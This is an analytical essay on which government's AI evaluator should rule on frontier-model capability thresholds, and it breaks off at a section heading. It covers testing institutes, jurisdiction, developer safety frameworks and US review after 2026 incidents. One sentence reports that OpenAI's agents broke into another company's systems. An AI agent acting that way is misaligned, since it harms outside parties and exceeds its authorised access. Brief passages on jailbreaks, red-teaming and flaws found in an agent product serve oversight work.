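# Which Country's Evaluator Decides Whether a Frontier AI Model Has Crossed a Danger Threshold

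## What it means for a government evaluator to rule on a threshold

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes that test these models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies run their own tests, but *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document for the first such institute, argues that only governments can test for national-security risks because the work needs very sensitive knowledge. Institutes in several countries may test the same model, but those countries have no agreed rule for deciding whose conclusion counts if the institutes disagree.

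Suppose a developer has trained a new model and plans to sell it worldwide. It has publicly promised to stop training and withhold release if the model becomes able to break into a well-defended company network without human help, unless adequate safeguards are in place by then. Institute A, in the developer's own country, sees the model fail every attempt and concludes that it has not crossed the threshold. Institute B, abroad, reaches the same conclusion. Institute C, also abroad, gives the model better software tools and ten times the computing budget, sees it succeed in two of twenty attempts, and concludes that it has crossed the threshold. The developer never specified whose conclusion would trigger its promise.

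That promise is a pause commitment. The level of ability in it is a capability threshold, which is a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers a commitment or a legal duty. A, B and C are evaluators, meaning bodies outside the developer that test models. A is in the developer's home country, where the company is based and does most of its training. B and C are in market countries, where the company only offers the model.

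All three did pre-deployment testing, which takes place before a model's public release. This is now routine in the United States. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's testing body and part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that a model's refusals do not hide what it can do.

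### Four steps from a test to a consequence

Saying that an institute "decided" a model was too dangerous conflates four acts: measuring the model's performance, concluding what it can do, ruling on whether it has crossed the threshold, and enforcing a consequence. Different people may carry out these acts under different rules, and countries can differ on any of them.

Measuring means running tests and recording the results. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) described its methods in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). They include automated question sets, red-teaming (in which experts probe a model and try to break its safeguards), and trials of AI agents that use tools and act with some independence. The institute also uses "uplift" studies, which measure how much more harm a person could do with the model than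 with existing tools such as web search. In one early exercise, it compared the scores of a series of language models on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

Two competent institutes can test the same model and record different numbers. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes, through prompts, tools and computing time, to bring out a model's full ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which links the institutes of nine countries and the EU, has only partly agreed on how to approach elicitation. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agree that a test may measure a model's best possible performance or its performance in expected use, depending on the purpose.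 They have not agreed on what an evaluator should prioritize when money, people and time are short. Institute C tested for the model's best possible performance, but the members' shared principles do not make A and B wrong for doing less.

An evaluator also needs access to the model to measure anything, and getting it late leaves less time for elicitation before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days.

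A finding is an evaluator's conclusion about what a model can do, and reaching one from a test score requires an argument. A 60% score in microbiology does not by itself show whether a novice could grow a pathogen with the model's help. UK AISI and the security firm Trail of Bits made such an argument about cyber-attacks. Experts at the firm broke an attack down into separate tasks, and the researchers compared language models' performance on each task with that of human experts. They concluded that the models available at the time might make a novice more capable on a limited number of tasks. This conclusion was an expert judgement, and the study had no baseline for how people performed without a model's help.

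The invented case has the same gap. Two successes in twenty attempts is a 10% success rate. If attempts are independent, an attacker who can try twenty times has a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of getting in at least once, and by that measure the model is plainly "able" to break in. If the defenders would notice the first failure and lock the intruder out, 10% is the better figure. Each reading rests on what evaluators call a risk model, a theory of how the measured ability would lead to harm. The Network's discussions also left open whether evaluations should use risk models at all. So A and C could share all their data and still reach different conclusions.

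A ruling is a decision, binding on the developer by law or by its own promise, that a model has or has not crossed a threshold. UK AISI does not make rulings. The UK AI Safety Institute explained in 2024 that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe", offers its feedback without warranty, and is not responsible for developers' release decisions. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the British framework, including the absence of defined risk thresholds and of any power to restrict or halt deployment. So no British official has a legal threshold to apply or the authority to apply one. If a pause commitment does not name a judge, the developer rules on its own model by default.

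British policy groups disagree about how closely an evaluator's findings should be tied to regulatory rulings. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, wants a dedicated regulator that can compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when harms appear. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports its complaint that UK AISI's testing has no connection to regulatory action. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns against turning UK AISI itself into a regulator, since that would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. The two positions can be reconciled, because a separate regulator could rule on UK AISI's findings. Ministers have committed to neither position. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026)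 reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing in August 2026 but would not rule out legislation.

Enforcing means imposing a consequence, such as a fine or an order to withdraw the model. Enforcement can lag well behind the law, as it has in South Korea, whose AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists fines that companies can face for violating corrective orders or refusing government inspections. But the science ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year, which according to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim covers investigations and corrective orders as well as fines. Two governments could therefore agree that a model has crossed a threshold, while only one of them imposes consequences on the developer.

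### What the institutes may do

The same division of labour explains why institutes with similar names have very different powers. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the commerce secretary announced the new name, as Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports. In September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the US Department of Commerce, and the body now appears on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. The abbreviation CAISI still appears in its publications and is more familiar. Under either name, the institute tests models by voluntary agreement.

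The EU's AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The strictest rules apply to systemic-risk models, which the Act singles out for the scale of harm they could cause. The law's current text, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, allows the office to evaluate a model and the Commission to demand access to it, with fines for refusal. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) makes clear that this access can include the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* provides the power to act on the results.

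Japan's institute has a supporting role. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) traces its position to a government strategy document and says its secretariat is inside a public agency. It has signed memoranda with Anthropic (Japan AI Safety Institute, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。*, 2025) and OpenAI (Japan AI Safety Institute, *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。*, 2026). The published summaries of these memoranda mention exchanging information and views on evaluation, but include no promise of access to any model.

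South Korea's institute opened in November 2024, before the legislature passed the law that provides for it, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Its task is to research and analyse risks. ITIF, a Washington think tank, urged legislators in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) to amend the Act so that the institute could test models already in use, which implies that the Act as passed gave it no such mandate. The minister has the power to investigate suspected violations, according to Shin & Kim.

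| Body | Legal basis | Access to models | Power to stop anything | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Commerce Department directives | Voluntary agreements | None in its published remit | NIST |
| UK AISI | Part of a government department; no statutory powers | Developers' goodwill | None | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee |
| AI Office (EU) | AI Act | Compulsory, with fines for refusal | The Commission may have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market | European Commission |
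| Japan AISI | Government strategy | Memoranda on sharing methods | None in its published remit | Japan AI Safety Institute |
| AI Safety Research Institute (South Korea) | AI Basic Act | No clear mandate to test models in use (September 2025) | None of its own; the ministry handles corrective orders | ITIF, Shin & Kim |

An institute without powers may still belong to a government that has them, or that can get what it wants by asking, as the White House did in September. An institute may also have its own interests in a dispute. CAISI's remit includes representing the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This gives a foreign regulator a reason to want its own test before accepting a CAISI finding of "below the threshold", though it does not show that CAISI's findings favour American developers.

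### A ban on sale and a halt to training

The one strong power in the table concerns the market. Article 93 lets the Commission have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and its text does not mention training. (It also allows the Commission to request "mitigation measures" after an evaluation has raised serious concern about systemic risk, and a lawyer might try to stretch that phrase to cover a training run.)

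A ban on sale can apply in one country and not in another. If C's government bans the model and the other two allow it, the developer can block customers in C's country and sell elsewhere. Each government then gets the outcome it chose. This works less well for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The Commons committee calls such models difficult to control once released, and a national ban does little about copies already in circulation.

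A halt to training cannot vary by country. Training produces one set of weights, so if the developer stops, the more capable model does not exist anywhere, even in countries whose institutes saw no danger. If the developer continues, a ban in C's country does not remove the risk that someone steals the model or that it causes harm while the developer uses it internally. The Commons committee rightly treats controls on training and internal use as a separate gap from the power to halt deployment, since a regulator could have that power without those controls.

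Who can compel a halt depends on jurisdiction, a state's authority to make rules and enforce them. International law recognises several grounds for making rules, and three matter here. Under the territorial ground, a state may regulate what happens within its borders. Under the nationality ground, it may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Under the effects ground, whose limits states dispute, it may regulate conduct abroad that does substantial harm at home. Competition authorities have used this ground against cartels that fixed prices in another country. A country that a dangerous model could badly harm might rely on it to pass a law about training done abroad.

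Enforcing that law is harder. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. That is still the ordinary rule, so inspectors cannot enter a foreign data centre without the host state's consent. To stop a training run against the developer's will, a government normally needs the company, its staff or its computers to be on its own territory. For most frontier models, that government is the one in the developer's home country. The Commons committee observes that firms with headquarters in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. If a developer rents computers abroad, the government of the country where they are located also has some power over it.

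Market countries can still apply pressure. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, reports that the EU's rules cover any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever it is headquartered. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts that maximum at more than 9 billion euros for a company like Alphabet. According to CSET's translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), South Korea requires foreign AI companies operating there to appoint a local representative, so the government has someone in the country to deal with. A developer might stop training to keep its place in a large market, but it might also leave the market and keep training, in which case the market country would have used its strongest form of pressure without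 getting the halt.

A pause commitment can overcome this limit, because a developer can commit to acting on a finding from a country that could not compel it. But the commitment has to specify whose finding counts, and people who have thought about the problem give five different answers.

- The developer could agree in advance on an evaluator whose finding will bind it, though this invites regulator shopping: choosing a location, a launch order or an evaluator in order to get the most lenient decision.
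- The home country could rule for everyone, since it is normally the only one able to compel a halt to training.
- Each market country could rule for itself, so that a model might be on sale in one country and under a ban in the next.
- Any recognised country could test on behalf of the others, under a mutual recognition agreement like those by which countries accept one another's tests, inspections or certificates in conformity assessment, the procedure that checks whether a product meets legal requirements.
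- A joint or international body could make a single ruling, which the participating governments would agree to enforce.

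## The view that the developer may choose its evaluator by agreement

A developer can settle in advance whose finding counts by choosing an evaluator, giving it the model before release and promising to abide by its conclusion. Leading companies have done the first two since 2023, choosing which government institutes to deal with and letting them test unreleased models under voluntary agreements. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not promised to abide by the institutes' conclusions.

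The main argument for the arrangement is speed. By November 2024, a year after it opened, UK AISI had tested 16 models without a statutory power to demand any of them. Hersey (2024) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that, according to officials, companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic came forward because the institute was "world leading". CAISI's 40-odd evaluations also required the developers' consent. The European Commission, which relied on legislation, could not use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models until August 2026.

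Voluntary agreements have also given evaluators deep access. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI gave UK AISI "helpful-only" variants of its systems, which do not refuse requests, and let it read the reasoning of the monitor that checks for unsafe behaviour. UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its products and retrained its filters in response. CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A company would have reason to share less if it expected its tester to fine it. The Tony Blair Institute bases its case against making UK AISI a regulator on a similar concern.

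Finally, an agreement lets a country test a model that it could not force a foreign company to hand over. UK AISI tested 16 models in its first year, including one from OpenAI, an American company. It would not have tested that model under a rule that sent each model only to its home country's institute.

### From Bletchley to the 2026 agreements

The practice began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that governments and leading companies would work together to test new models before release. The participants did not publish detailed terms. By February 2024, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were asking the British institute how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk, according to The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, which relays a Financial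 Times story. No policy stopped a company from releasing a model that the institute had found risky.

Google let UK AISI test Gemini Ultra, and the institute confirmed in May 2024 that it had tested a frontier model before deployment, without naming the model. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, drawing on reporting by Politico, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models before deployment, and that only Google DeepMind, based in London, had done so. Some people close to the companies disputed this, but outsiders could not check because nobody would discuss unreleased models.

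Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that AI companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's principal relationship was with the US institute. A committee of British MPs, however, asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access, in breach of the Bletchley agreement, and to publish the developer's stated reason, as Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*.

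Britain and the United States tried to make the choice of institute matter less. On 1 April 2024 they signed a memorandum of understanding, which does not have the force of a treaty. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* promised that the two institutes would work "seamlessly". The UK government's official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), is more modest. It says the institutes would develop a shared approach to evaluations, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They would share information as far as national laws and contracts allowed. The summary contains no procedure for cases in which the two institutes reach opposite findings.

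The first American agreements followed in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes memoranda under which OpenAI and Anthropic would give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work closely with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, notes that the memoranda are not legally binding. SC Media reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the deal and said testing should happen "at the national level". He was probably contrasting the US government with California, whose legislature passed its own AI safety bill that week, rather than with the British government.

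These agreements survived a change of president, but in a different form. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST disclosed that the earlier ones had been renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. CAISI had also just changed directors. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) says that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out after four days in the job, and that Chris Fall took over. If a developer had named the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 as the judge of its pause commitment, that judge would have had a new name, new instructions and new leadership by May 2026.

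### What an agreement settles and what it leaves open

Public descriptions of the agreements cover timing, model version, confidentiality and feedback. The institute may see the model before release, afterwards or both, and often receives a version with weaker safeguards than the public will get. The 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments, and experts from other government agencies may take part. The institute usually reports weaknesses privately to the company, which can then fix them. NIST describes the purpose as "driving voluntary product improvements".

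None of these terms requires the developer to act on a finding. If CAISI concluded that a model had crossed a capability threshold, the company could release it the next day without breaching any published term. The descriptions also contain no rule for resolving conflicts with another institute's findings, and the confidentiality terms can make such conflicts hard to detect. A developer can in principle use its agreement with either institute to limit what that institute tells the other, because the US-UK memorandum makes sharing subject to contracts. Classified results may be even harder to share abroad.

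Under such terms, the order in which institutes get access largely determines whose findings count, as a rule of jurisdiction otherwise would. In the invented case, only Institute C, with ten times the computing budget, got the model to break into a network. Suppose the developer gives the model to A six weeks before launch, to B a week before, and to C on launch day. A has time to report problems and see them fixed. B can run its standard tests but has little time for elicitation. C may do the best work of the three, but by the time it finishes, customers are using the model, competitors have studied it, and withdrawing it would cost far more than delaying it would have. Only the findings of A and perhaps B can affect the release, even though the developer never declared A the judge.

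This effect is weaker when a finding is so alarming that the company would recall the product, or when authorities in the market country can legally order a withdrawal, as the European Commission can. Even access six weeks before launch is late for halting training, because the training run is normally over by then. For its finding to stop training, an evaluator would need access to intermediate versions of the model, and the published descriptions of the government agreements include no commitment to provide it.

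### Who makes the final call inside the company

Whether an outside finding binds a developer depends on the developer's own safety framework, which sets capability thresholds and the developer's response when a model reaches them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, gives the "ultimate determination" on risk, and on any resulting plans for development or deployment, to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, must approve a risk report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already create. Otherwise they receive the decision after it is made.

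The policy does provide for outside review, by reviewers whom Anthropic selects and the trust must approve. They may have no financial interest in the company, and they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation. They receive the risk report with minimal redactions and have 30 days to comment publicly, including on whether the redactions were reasonable. The policy does not require review by any country or government institute. The timing also limits the reviewers' influence, because they get the report within a week of its submission to the board, when executives have already approved it. Anthropic has said that it will try to move the review earlier.

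External review is compulsory only if Anthropic has heavily redacted the report and has concluded that a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research, although the trust can ask for a review at any time. So whether an outsider must check Anthropic's reasoning depends partly on Anthropic's own conclusion about the threshold.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026. One executive explained, according to Semafor, that promising to stop alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company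 had always been free to revise the policy, though he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two cases. If it has developed or is about to develop a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Anthropic judges whether either case applies, and warns that it will often lack the information to be sure.

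OpenAI's arrangement is similar. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. The Decoder adds that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. The group may consider outside opinions as evidence, but the framework names no institute whose finding is decisive. In its account of external testing, OpenAI says that independent evaluations "supplement" its own. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI still used the framework's thresholds when it made its own ruling, announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, that the model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

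The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise leaves approval to the company's own governance bodies. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company aims to inform "appropriate government authorities", but the framework does not specify which country's authorities these are.

Companies have recently brought private evaluators closer to their work than any others. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The protocols cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication, which is more procedure than the public descriptions of the government agreements contain. But the organisations only assess, and the framework still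 leaves the decision to management.

### An outside reviewer disagrees

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, disagreed about Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if, among other conditions, the company observes or expects AI progress at double the baseline pace, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR read the private version and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

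The gap was small. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that the models had not crossed the threshold in July. On 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The filing does not credit METR, and the two organisations were answering somewhat different questions, so the episode is weak evidence that an outside finding influenced the company.

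It is better evidence of who has the power to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic defined the threshold, revised the definition in April and again in July, shared the data, held a right to redact non-public information from METR's review, and then made the decision. In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and whether any of the review's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

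### Can the developer drop its judge?

The main objection to this view, which follows from that list of powers, is that a developer that chooses its evaluator can also dismiss it. Anthropic's board can amend the policy on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, after consulting the trust. The company need only publish the new version by the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between February and July 2026. If one of them had named UK AISI to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, the next could have removed it, even after an unwelcome draft finding.

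In commercial arbitration, two firms that distrust each other's courts name an arbitrator in their contract. Once a dispute begins, neither firm can replace the arbitrator on its own, and courts in most countries will enforce the award. A developer that makes a pause commitment to the public has no counterparty to prevent it from replacing its evaluator. The law only partly fills this gap. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they may change it if they publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

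Defenders of voluntary commitments reply that a developer deals with the same institutes, customers and recruits year after year, and would pay for a broken promise. The logic is that of a repeated game. Suppose that ignoring an adverse finding brings a one-time gain *g*. If others notice, which happens with probability *p*, the company loses an amount *l* in every later period, and it values each period at a fraction *d* of the one before. Keeping the promise then pays as long as

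*g* ≤ *p* × *l* × *d* / (1 − *d*).

If discovery is certain and *d* is 0.9, the company will resist any temptation worth up to nine periods' losses. If *d* falls to 0.5 because the company expects the race to be decided soon, the limit drops to one period's loss. If *d* stays at 0.9 but outsiders have only a one-in-five chance of learning about the finding, the limit is 1.8 periods' losses. Confidential testing lowers *p*, and a close race lowers *d* and raises *g*. Reputation is therefore weakest when a very capable model is ready and a rival is near, which is the situation pause commitments are meant for.

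Anthropic's chief executive makes the more hopeful case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which describes a "race to the top" in which good practices spread because they attract staff and sometimes customers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in it. His best recent example is embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to unilaterally in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI named its own within months, though it had another reason to invite outsiders in, since its agents had broken into another company's systems in July. Amodei also has an obvious interest in this account, but the practice did spread without a law.

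Companies also sometimes hold back without an outside order. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nine months earlier, it had dropped its promise to pause. The pause is evidence against the idea that a developer will stop only when compelled, but it is little evidence of whether a developer would accept a finding it thought was wrong.

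A stricter form of agreement could answer part of the objection. The developer would name the evaluator, the threshold and the minimum elicitation effort before training began, and any change of evaluator would apply only to later models. The evaluator could publish only that its finding was adverse, which would raise *p* without revealing how to misuse the model. However, neither company seems to regard choosing its own evaluator as the final arrangement. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, and that countries harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to carry out pre-deployment evaluations.

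Even a strict agreement would hold only as long as the developer's own government tolerated it. American companies' agreements with UK AISI did not keep access open when the White House asked them to hold back new models in September 2026.

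## The view that the developer's home country should rule

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior administration official told Politico why the White House had asked American developers to keep new models from British testers: "because they're American companies". The official was claiming only the first review for the United States. A fuller version of the view also gives the home country the final decision, binding on everyone, about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In the invented case, Institute A's finding would stand, and Institute C's two successes would change nothing for the developer.

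### Why the home country

Supporters of this view start from the fact that normally only the home government can compel a developer to halt training. They can also argue that if any of several governments could order a halt, the most cautious would decide for all of them. That government might lose very little by ordering one, since the jobs, tax revenue and military uses would mostly be elsewhere. A home government would lose those benefits itself, so it has to weigh them against the danger.

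Secrets come next. Whether a model can break into a well-defended network depends on how well real networks are defended, and the people who know that about American military systems are American officials. A foreign institute can run its own tests but cannot compare the results with classified knowledge of those systems. Each further institute that holds a version without safeguards is also one more place from which a thief could take it. (This worry applies to the home country too. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that sensitive model details concentrated in federal systems could attract attackers.)

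The third argument is that a model that finds software flaws helps whoever has it first, so a government wants to search and repair its own systems before the model spreads. According to Stan, the official said the September request was meant to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. This is a sensible reason for a delay of some weeks, but a poor reason for leaving the ruling to one country permanently, because it no longer applies once the repairs are done. Britain also has the same interest in an early look, since its hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones.

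### How the American system took shape in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyber-attacks and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides whether a model has reached that level after consulting other officials.

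The second task was to design a voluntary framework. It lets a developer ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who receive it early. The order counts the 30 days back from the date the developer plans to give the model to those partners, though many news accounts count them back from public release.

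The NSA director's decision resembles a ruling on a capability threshold, but the order attaches no compulsory consequence to it. The order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing models. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not become "covered" for that reason.

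Ten days later the government used a compulsory power. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards for general use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export-control directive that arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. HSF Kramer calls the directive the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

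The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. It replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* adds that Amazon researchers reportedly found the jailbreak. It also mentions a possible fear that a China-linked group would get access to Mythos, but treats this as unconfirmed because it comes from anonymous sources.

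A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed this publicly. Fable 5 began to return worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, according to The Next Web, Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security weaknesses, help write standards for later models, and tell officials about malicious use.

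The episode counts against the argument from secrets. According to HSF Kramer, US officials had seen the model before its release and worked with Anthropic to reduce the risks. Within days of the launch, the government reversed course over a technique that outsiders had reportedly found. As Anthropic describes it, the directive did not rest on a finding that either model had crossed a stated threshold. It restricted access by nationality, and American users would have kept their access if Anthropic had been able to identify them.

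Two weeks later, on 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6. The article cited one unnamed source and named the offices as the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI confirmed the request the next day in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), without naming the offices.

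Accounts differ slightly on how tightly the government controlled access. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that around 20 companies received the model and that the government had approved them. OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It also said that the strongest version, Sol, did not reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The home government had therefore restricted a model that OpenAI itself judged to be below its own highest threshold. The restriction lasted until July, when the administration cleared a broad launch, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

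### The unpublished framework

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete but would not describe its contents. Outsiders know about it mostly from unnamed people who attended or heard about White House briefings the next day. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. The review uses high-security storage and detailed logs of who has accessed a model. No single office runs the review. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, shares the lead with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' sources could not tell whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted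 partner.

Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, rather than at an early stage, which matters a great deal for pause commitments. The best argument for home rule is that only the home country can stop training, but as far as outsiders can tell, the American system examines models when training is usually over. None of the 2026 restrictions ordered a company to stop training. The June directive came closest, because it barred Anthropic's foreign staff from two models they might have been working on.

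Critics doubt that the framework is voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI could hardly ignore a request made two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models offline. HSF Kramer warns that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for a developer to stay out. Their inference is reasonable given the order of events, though OpenAI said it agreed because it saw cooperation as the fastest way to a broad release.

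Two later steps brought in private checkers. On 29 September, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. On 3 December, Reuters reported that six of the largest AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The White House also set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. An auditor of internal controls checks whether a company follows its procedures, not whether a model has crossed a threshold. The companies could therefore meet both deadlines without anyone having settled whose finding on a threshold prevails.

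### The dispute over British access

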